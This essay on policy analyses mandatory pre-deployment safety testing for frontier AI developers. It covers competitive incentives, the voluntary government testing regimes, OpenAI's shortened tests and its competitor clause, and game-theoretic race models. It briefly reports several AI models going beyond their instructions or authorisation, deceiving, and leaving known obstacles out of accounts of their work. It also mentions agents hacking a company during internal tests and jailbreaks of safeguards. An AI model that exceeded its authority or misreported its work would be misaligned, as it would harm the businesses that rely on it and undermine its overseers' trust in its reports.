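# Mandatory pre-deployment testing as a common floor for AI developers

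## What is a testing floor, and which competition is it meant to change?

A testing floor is the minimum safety testing that every frontier AI developer must complete before releasing a new model. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They sell similar products to much the same customers, and each week of testing delays revenue from a finished product. Supporters of a testing floor want to stop any of these companies from getting ahead by testing less than the others.

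Suppose two developers have similar models nearly ready, and thorough testing of either would take eight weeks. One developer tests for all eight weeks, while the other stops after two, having found nothing alarming so far, and releases its model. For six weeks, the second developer has the better product on the market, signs up customers who may not switch later, and collects revenue that its rival forgoes. This commercial gain from releasing a comparable model earlier is the head start. If the careful developer expects its rival to stop at two weeks, it has a reason to do the same. Then neither gets a head start, and both release models that nobody has tested thoroughly.

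The developers also would not suffer most of the harm if something went wrong. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, observes that the risks spread across whole populations while developers and users get most of the benefits. It argues that competition between American developers encourages them to skimp on safety measures, and it cites a press report that OpenAI had pushed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date.

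If the law requires both developers to complete the same eight weeks of tests, the hasty one can no longer gain six weeks on the careful one by skipping some. How well this works depends on exactly what the law requires and how much testing affects the competition between the two companies.

### What the testing consists of

Pre-deployment testing means examining a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before outside users can access it. In a capability test, evaluators try to find the worst things the model could help someone do, such as break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. A commercial model normally refuses such requests, so testing it as sold would measure its refusals rather than its underlying capabilities. For that reason, developers often give US government testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to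 the National Institute of Standards and Technology's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Safeguards need separate tests, in which evaluators attack the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. They mostly use jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers when it should refuse. In 2024, *Certified Safe* described jailbreaking as hardly a challenge, with many new and effective attacks appearing every month even in the public academic literature.

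Evaluators can also review the developer's own evidence, and *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme based largely on such review. The regulator lists requirements for the particular model, the developer plans and runs an experiment to meet each one, and the regulator verifies the experiments and compares the results with the list. This saves the regulator from running every test itself, but it relies on honest reporting, and *Certified Safe* concedes that a firm seeking approval might falsify its data.

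A developer can do all of this work in-house. A third-party evaluator is a private organisation or government body that tests independently of the developer. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares private and government evaluators for the United States. He argues that private auditors might keep politics out of the decision, but that developers would be paying them and they would have more trouble than a government agency getting classified information.

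### From licensing proposals to voluntary tests

The early proposals included much more than testing. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before anyone deployed a model. The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that his company supported pre-deployment risk assessments as part of licensing. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make a pre-deployment testing programme one of the conditions of a developer's licence.

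*Certified Safe*, which collects these statements, develops the idea in full. Under what it calls approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Advocates compare this with how US authorities approve new aircraft designs and medicines. For AI, *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval both before training and before release. A developer planning a model above a large threshold of computing power would first need an authorisation covering the training timeline, the expected growth in capability and the agreed security measures. After training, it would need a second approval to deploy the model. *Certified Safe* acknowledges difficulties, including that nobody yet had a complete list of what a safe model must demonstrate, or reliable experiments to demonstrate it.

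Congress did not adopt any of this. At the time of *Certified Safe*, the only American measures were reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, whose threshold was too high to cover any existing model. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe as a lighter and more flexible law built around transparency. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill that would require government testing before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Blumenthal justifies the bill by pointing to competition, saying that AI companies "have rushed to market" with products that often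 lack basic testing.

Meanwhile, governments had begun to test models by agreement with developers, through new national institutes, the first of which was Britain's. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presents testing as a way to understand the technology so that regulation could follow. The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office and is not a regulator. Its staff study, among other subjects, misuse in cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and whether models can carry out AI research or copy themselves without human help. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute meant its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as declarations that a system was safe or unsafe. This approach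 had changed little by December 2026, when the Prime Minister, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations.

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. (By the end of November 2026 the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.) OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. These agreements are voluntary,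 and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out at the time that the center had no permanent legal standing. An executive order of June 2026 kept the voluntary approach and, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

Every large American developer now has an agreement for government testing, but any of them can withdraw, so there is no floor. This is Sexton's main objection to the present arrangement. In the example of the two developers, the hasty one could let the government's testers in when it had time to spare and keep them out when a rival was about to launch.

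### Four different requirements

"Mandatory testing" can mean a duty to test, to let an outsider test, to publish the results, or to pass before release. Laws and bills combine these duties differently and vary widely in how much they constrain a hasty developer.

A duty to test that doesn't specify how leaves most of the choices to the developer. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to perform model evaluations. Whether two weeks of testing would satisfy such a duty depends on the wording. Schuett and colleagues contrast broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as an obligation to evaluate for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce,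 but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They advise regulators to begin mostly with principles, oversee closely how developers comply, and move towards rules over time. That may be sensible while the science is young, but it has a drawback for a testing floor, because two developers can both comply with a broad principle while doing very different amounts of work.

When an outsider does the testing, the developer no longer decides alone what to test and how thoroughly. But unless another rule applies, the developer can still release the model after evaluators report a serious weakness. Sexton finds this gap in two proposals from members of the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, which provide for private auditors licensed by the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after an auditor had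 warned of imminent catastrophe, but neither proposal requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This requirement works through other people's reactions, because customers and journalists can compare developers' testing, and a thin report may embarrass the company behind it. A duty to publish does not by itself make the testing longer.

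Only a duty to pass makes release depend on the test results. It requires a power to block, meaning legal authority to forbid or delay a release based on those results. Sexton explicitly calls for models that fail their review to be kept off the market. *Certified Safe* argues that this has the further benefit of making firms test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator will usually demand more assurance than a firm would demand of itself.

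Such a power can also be very narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, which contains all four duties in some form. Covered developers would have to test their models, submit to regular outside review and publish reports on new models. To stop a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge, and it could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

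A government can also block a model without having any testing requirement. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company had told officials about a jailbreak. Sexton complains that no systematic evaluation preceded the order, and that a rival model of similar ability faced nothing comparable. A country can therefore have a testing floor without a power to block, or a power to block without a testing floor. If it has only the floor, the hasty developer must run the tests but can still ignore the results.

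### Three things developers compete on

People use the term "AI race" for several kinds of competition. Developers may compete by putting in less safety effort, meaning the time, staff and computing power used to make a model safe, whether or not it is tested. They also compete to release models earlier and to increase their cap.ability pace, which is how fast they improve the capability of their models, including those they never release.

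A testing floor acts directly on safety effort by setting a minimum amount of testing for every covered developer. But it affects only the effort that goes into the tests or that a developer needs to do well on them. A company could meet the floor in full and still spend less on safety research that no test measures.

The floor affects release dates indirectly. If two developers must both do eight weeks of tests, one that finished training six weeks earlier because its researchers worked faster will still release six weeks earlier. The floor removes the part of a head start that came from skipping tests, and it may delay everyone's release. *Certified Safe* accepts that approval would lengthen the time to market, and it warns that the tolerable delay may be quite small in an industry where, it says, no lead lasts longer than a year.

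The connection with the pace of capability development is looser still. While evaluators examine one model, the developer's researchers can be training the next. The company can also use the new model on its own projects before release, or without ever releasing it. A test required only before release to outside users does not cover this internal deployment. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among the ways a firm might evade approval, and it recommends regulating from early development onwards, which a pre-release floor does not do, partly to prevent such evasion. A floor could still affect the pace, since testing takes staff and computing power and a later release delays revenue, but these effects depend on the developer's own budget and choices.

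The advocates also generally don't want to slow development. Sexton says explicitly that this is not the goal, and *Certified Safe* treats any drag on American innovation as a problem to minimise. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. A pause like this directly affects the pace of capability development, but a testing floor would not oblige any competitor to match it. That would require a common limit on the speed of capability research that binds every developer.

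Whether a testing floor removes the advantage of skipping safety work is therefore a separate question from whether it slows capability development. It could well remove that advantage without slowing capability development, since two developers might run identical tests on every model they sell and still train the next ones as fast as their money and chips allow.

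## What does a developer gain today by cutting safety work?

The case for a testing floor assumes that a developer profits by testing less than its rivals. How much it profits depends on how soon rivals catch up, how many customers move to the newest model, and whether those customers stay. Only the first of these has a decent public measure.

### What a few weeks are worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts how long each model keeps the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

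By that measure, the hasty developer's six-week head start looks large. A model that would have led for seven weeks could lose six of those weeks to additional testing.

But this count tracks models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini, so the company held the lead for 194 days from September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for a few weeks until OpenAI's o3 overtook it in April 2025, and the next three leaders (o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) also came from OpenAI. A rival that released a model six weeks late while OpenAI was ahead would not have lost the lead, because OpenAI already held it.

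Epoch also counts any rise in the score, however small, as a change at the top. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. Few customers would notice a 0.3-point difference. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model released six weeks late is less than two points behind.

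How much revenue a company loses by delaying a release for testing depends on whether people who choose a rival's model in the meantime stay with it, which is unknown. Suppose a company's revenue is running at $50 billion a year and doubling annually, and its growth stops completely for six weeks while it finishes testing. If growth then resumes from where it stopped, the company earns about $5.3 billion, or 7 per cent, less that year than it would have. If all the customers it missed sign up on release day, it loses only about $240 million. Even the lower figure assumes that all of the company's growth depends on the new model, which is unlikely.

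Investors may matter more than lost sales. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that this money "bets on speed" and keeps the companies from slowing down. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company in that position might fear looking slow even if a delay lost it few customers. But it might also fear a safety scandal, so it's hard to say whether investors, on balance, encourage or discourage cutting safety work.

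### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that a developer has cut safety work comes from one newspaper report. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, wrote that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers said their work had become less thorough and that they had too few resources, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Other outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025),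 but they drew on the same reporting and so don't corroborate it.

The report also said that OpenAI had run some of the misuse tests it had promised only on older, less capable models. These tests examine, for example, whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and they need custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. Readers can check part of this allegation in OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini. As The Decoder pointed out, the report's result for a biological task after such extra training was for the older GPT-4o. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its development is finished. The company replied that these were nearly identical to the final models.

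OpenAI's main defence was automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy. In these accounts, OpenAI did not deny that its testing had become faster. Whether the testing got worse remains in dispute. An automated test may find in an afternoon what took a team of people weeks, but it may also miss problems that emerge only after long probing. One source quoted by Windows Central said testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work.

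Insiders have only inferred that competition played a role, but the dates are consistent with it. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release, which put OpenAI ahead for almost a year. OpenAI released o3 within weeks of losing the lead to Google.

How much a developer gains by cutting its tests depends a great deal on how long the tests would have been. A six-month test of o3 would have pushed its release from April to October 2025, and by then xAI's Grok 4 had matched its score on the Epoch index. A two-month test would have cost much less. OpenAI would have lost some weeks of sales, but no rival had overtaken o3 by mid-June, so it could still have launched a model ahead of its competitors'.

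Windows Central describes an earlier case, the rushed launch of GPT-4o in 2024, when OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, and both concern OpenAI, so they provide little evidence of how long other developers test.

### Safety policies that allow for rivals

Companies' own policies make the competition explicit. On 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards they require. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the new version also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor is less careful.

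A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in an area of capability if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. To avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after publication.

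There is some sense in letting a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if anyone can already get it from another company. But the least careful developer then influences everyone else's standard. Suppose several companies adopted a clause like this and one rival released a poorly protected model. Each company could lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level, remain slightly better, and still be following its policy.

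The framework's text shows that OpenAI has permitted itself to lower safeguards for this reason, but not whether it has done so. The clause seems to have remained in force for some time. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting it. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still defined that level by the April 2025 version of the framework.

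The 2025 framework also dropped OpenAI's requirement to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, according to Fortune. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through usage rules for its products. That reason is plausible and unrelated to competition, but the change still reduced the testing OpenAI requires.

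Anthropic also loosened its commitments in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This change doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model it would previously have held back, and later that year the company delayed some of its own work for safety reasons.

### Releases that developers held back

Developers do not always gain by cutting safety work. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than previous models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task, according to Jackson (2026),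 in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The original launch could have come on any day in October, so the delay lasted about two and a half to seven weeks. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra during that time. In late October, it also released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, to paying users and outside developers, even though Terra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model but still allows its sale. Waiting to upgrade its best product was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than having nothing new to offer.

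It's unclear how much the wait improved safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That comparison is with the model already on sale, so GPT-6.2 could still be much safer than the version OpenAI withheld.

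Other developers also held back models or features in 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Meta delayed one of its Muse models, and OpenAI withheld cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. A restricted release usually costs less than a cancelled one, because the company can still charge the customers who get access.

Some of the delays affected training as well as release. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Three months later the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Anthropic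 also postponed a stage of training. Employees of both companies told the news site Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, though neither company announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Reputation, liability and fear of regulation could each explain this restraint, and all three favored it in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during internal tests that July. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. Nobody can tell from this case alone which pressure mattered most, or whether OpenAI would have acted the same way in a year with less pressure.

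OpenAI told Bloomberg that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A business that pays for an AI agent will notice when the agent exceeds its authority and misreports what it did, and may cancel its contract. The business would probably never learn that the model had helped a stranger design a weapon. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is therefore good evidence that developers hold back models whose faults would hurt their customers, but weaker evidence that they do so for the dangers to outsiders that capability tests mostly look for.

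### A coordination problem, or a market for safety?

Many supporters of binding rules don't accuse developers of bad faith. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, like that of the two developers who both end up cutting their tests short. On this account, a careful company keeps its promise only as long as it can withstand competition from companies that do less. OpenAI's competitor clause fits this account well, since the company wrote the conditions for relaxing its safeguards into its policy.

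In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow its improvement of frontier capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that each company can slow only its own development. They argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

This argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a few weeks of tests. OpenAI delayed its best model by weeks, and when the successor arrived, the company claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI could evidently withstand a delay about as long as a serious round of testing. A smaller company, or one about to run out of money, might not have. Since OpenAI made the decision alone, it could decide differently next time. Jackson credits the company for holding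 the model back but argues that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

Developers could try to solve the problem by agreeing to test for longer, but Felstead explains that American competition law makes them wary. The authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as an illegal restriction of output, and even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop companies from cooperating. He proposes legal protection for joint work on safety. A government testing requirement would also avoid this difficulty, since companies would not need to make a deal with one another.

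The opposing view is that the market already rewards careful developers, so skipping tests loses customers as well as winning them. Felstead grants that safety may bring some profit if customers demand it or developers face the threat of costly regulation. OpenAI's marketing partly supports this. When it launched GPT-6.1 Terra, the company reported that the model held up well against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI presumably published this because it expects buyers to care. It also advertised a 50 per cent price cut and faster work at the launch, so safety is at most one of several things it thinks buyers want.

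Insurers could strengthen the incentive to test. If an insurer had to pay for the damage a model caused, it would want to see test results, and it might charge a careful developer or its customers less. This would work best for losses that can be priced and traced to a particular model, such as a deleted database. It would work poorly for a catastrophe larger than the insurer could pay for, or one that nobody could trace. To show that the market rewards testing, one would need to find lower premiums for well-tested models, or contracts that a developer lost because it had tested too little.

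### Who gains the most

A developer probably gains most from cutting safety work when it is level with its rivals, because a few weeks then decide who has the best model on offer. A company with a comfortable lead, as OpenAI had after GPT-4, can test for longer without losing its place. One that is well behind gains some earlier sales by rushing but still won't have the best model. The gain also depends on which tests the developer skips. If it skips tests for faults its customers would notice, it risks losing those customers, but it can skip tests for dangers to other people and probably keep its sales.

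This suggests that cutting safety work brings a real advantage, but its size is very uncertain. In the invented example, a six-week delay cost between less than half a per cent and about 7 per cent of a year's revenue, depending on whether customers came back. To narrow that range, researchers would need to know how many days each developer spent testing each model, how many of those days delayed the release, and how many customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed. The best evidence on testing times so far is what eight unnamed people told a newspaper about one company in 2025.

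## When does an equal requirement remove that gain?

If every developer must run the same tests, a developer can gain time on its rivals only by breaking the rule or by cutting safety work that the rule doesn't cover. An invented example helps show when a developer still benefits from doing either.

Two firms compete for a prize of 100, representing the profit from one generation of models. If both test or both skip testing, they split it evenly. If only one skips, it releases first and takes 80, leaving 20 for its rival. Testing costs 5. Every untested release also costs each firm 10, because an accident at one AI company frightens the other's customers too. The table gives the payoff of the firm named in the row.

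| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 45 | 5 |
| Firm skips | 70 | 30 |

If both firms test, each gets 50 and spends 5 on testing, which leaves 45. If both skip testing, each gets 50 but loses 20 from the two untested releases, which leaves 30. If only one firm skips testing, it keeps 70 of the 80 it gets, and the firm that tests is left with 5.

Skipping testing therefore gains a firm 25 whatever its rival does (70 instead of 45 if the rival tests, or 30 instead of 5 if it skips), so both firms skip. Each ends up 15 worse off than if both had tested, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

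A legal requirement changes a firm's choice if the expected penalty for skipping testing is more than 25. If the regulator catches every firm that skips, any penalty above 25 is enough. If it catches half of them, the penalty must exceed 50, and if it catches one in five, it must exceed 125, which is more than the whole prize. When the expected penalty is high enough, both firms test, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 45 instead of 30. Both firms therefore benefit from the requirement, even though each would skip testing if nobody enforced it.

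A regulator can easily catch a firm that runs no tests, because releases are public. If the regulator can block releases, it doesn't need to fine firms for skipping tests, since they cannot release until they have submitted their results. Catching a firm that runs the tests badly is harder.

The gain of 25 depends mostly on the head start. The lone skipper wins an extra 30 of the prize and saves 5 on testing, but loses 10 through the harm from its own release. If fewer customers stayed with the first company to release, and the lone skipper took only 60, its gain would shrink to 5. At 55 it would gain nothing, and the firms would test without any law. Nobody has measured how many customers do stay, so we don't know whether a real developer would gain by being the only one to skip testing.

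Firms that compete over many releases might also keep each other testing. Suppose two firms both test until either one skips, after which neither tests again. A firm that skips gains 25 once and loses 15 in every later round, so it would keep testing if it valued each round at more than 62.5 per cent of the one before. But this only works if firms can see how thoroughly their rivals test, and at present outsiders learn that mainly from leaks.

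Suppose the law requires only half of the safety work, and that this half takes half the time, costs half as much and prevents half the harm. Both firms do the required half. A firm that skips the rest while its rival does everything takes 65 of the prize instead of 50, saves 2.5 and loses 5 through the additional harm, so it still gains 12.5. Both firms therefore stop at the required half and earn 37.5 each. That is more than the 30 each earns when both skip all the safety work, but they now compete by skipping the half the law doesn't require.

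The example counts only what the firms lose. If each firm lost 10 from an untested release and the public lost 1,000, the firms would still make the same choices. The public's losses make the rule more worthwhile but don't change the penalty it needs.

### A race between teams of unequal skill

Real developers differ in ability, so a floor might seem to penalise whichever company needs shortcuts to keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams of differing capability. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the winner's project succeeds equals its safety level. If the project fails, it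 causes a disaster, which is worth zero to everyone.

A successful winner gets 1. The losers get 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a state in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent.

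The model has no minimum standard, but one is easy to add. Suppose the law requires both teams to choose at least 0.8. Each would prefer to go lower, so both choose exactly 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from both capabilities doesn't change which is larger, so the more capable team wins. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

The more capable team would also have won without the floor, because both teams had cut their safety to the same 0.5. Those cuts made the race more dangerous without putting either team ahead. Both teams also do better with the floor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the payoffs for the same model. Before the teams know which is more capable, each one's expected payoff rises in proportion to the winner's expected safety. In this example, the floor raises that payoff from 0.25 to 0.4.

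When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be before the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a floor of 0.5, the second team cannot go any lower, so the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.7 and still win. The leader wants to do this because a disaster would destroy its own prize.

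A floor can even raise the safety of a team that was already above it. Suppose two teams each know only their own capability, and one has the maximum capability of 1. Without a floor, that team chooses a safety level of 0.5. With a floor of 0.3, it chooses about 0.55, because a weaker rival can no longer catch up as much by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities. Requiring developers to publish capability test results without also setting a floor could therefore do some harm, because a developer that saw a close rival might cut its safety work. But companies already know roughly where they stand from public benchmarks, so publication might not add much.

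Under the windfall clause that Bova, Müller and Harack study, firms would promise a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing the race would then be less bad for them, which would reduce their incentive to rush. In the model, this works like lower enmity, so the leader can be more cautious. A testing floor instead leaves the prize as large as before but prevents firms from winning it by skipping the tests.

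The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and a floor that covers every aspect of a team's safety, whereas actual tests cover only some. It also fixes each team's capability in advance, so it cannot show whether firms would compete harder on research speed if they could no longer cut safety.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

In the race for a single prize, more safety was always better for the teams as a group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a benefit from speed and reaches a less favourable result. Firms earn a little in each development round and a large prize at the end. A safe firm pays a cost in every round. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. The model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy competitors that are doing well instead of calculating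 the best strategy.

Two firms that both rush at 1.5 times the safe speed collect the final prize 1.5 times as quickly, but each keeps it only if it avoids a setback. If the prize matters much more than the earnings along the way, the pair does better by rushing when the speed multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1. At s times the safe speed, this means the risk of a setback must be below 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent when s is 1.5.

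Each firm has more reason to rush than the two firms have together, because a firm that rushes alone wins the whole prize. If its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a rushing firm earns on average 3s(1 − p) times as much as a safe one, where s is the speed and p is the risk of a setback. Firms therefore end up copying the safe strategy only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent at a speed of 1.5.

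When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, firms would do better if they were all safe, but they all end up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Above 78 per cent, firms are safe anyway, so a rule has no effect. Below 33 per cent, a rule does harm because it slows firms down to prevent a risk worth taking for them.

For a testing floor, the speed advantage is probably smaller than 1.5. Suppose a careful developer takes 26 weeks to develop and test a model, and a hasty one takes 20 by skipping six weeks of testing. The hasty developer is 1.3 times as fast, and the dilemma zone runs from 23 to 74 per cent. Skipping six weeks of tests probably seldom brings a 23 per cent chance of losing everything, so in this model a testing floor would usually do harm.

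But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the firms in the race. Their results hold when setbacks also hit the other firms, but this still leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, then at a speed of 1.3 testing would be better for society as a whole whenever the risk was above about 2 per cent. The firms would still rush at any risk below 74 per cent, because their own payoffs would be unchanged. Whether a testing floor improves welfare in this model therefore depends mostly on how much harm an untested AI system could do to people who neither make nor buy it.

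The advice also changes when the final prize is far off and firms care mainly about what they earn in each round. In the paper's main example, a round's market is worth 4 and safety costs each firm 1. Two safe firms split the market and keep 1 each, while two unsafe firms keep 2 each before any setback. If nobody catches them, the unsafe pair does better unless the risk of a setback is above 50 per cent. Firms in this slower race tend to be careful voluntarily, and Han and colleagues find that, for a range of fairly low risks, governments should encourage them to take more risk.

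Frontier AI has features of both races. Companies earn money from each model, and a new model takes the lead every few weeks, as in the slow race. Some of their leaders and investors also expect a decisive breakthrough, and a company that believes it is close to one has the incentives of the fast race. Han and colleagues consider it crucial to know which race is under way. A regulator can't easily find out, because the answer depends partly on what executives believe.

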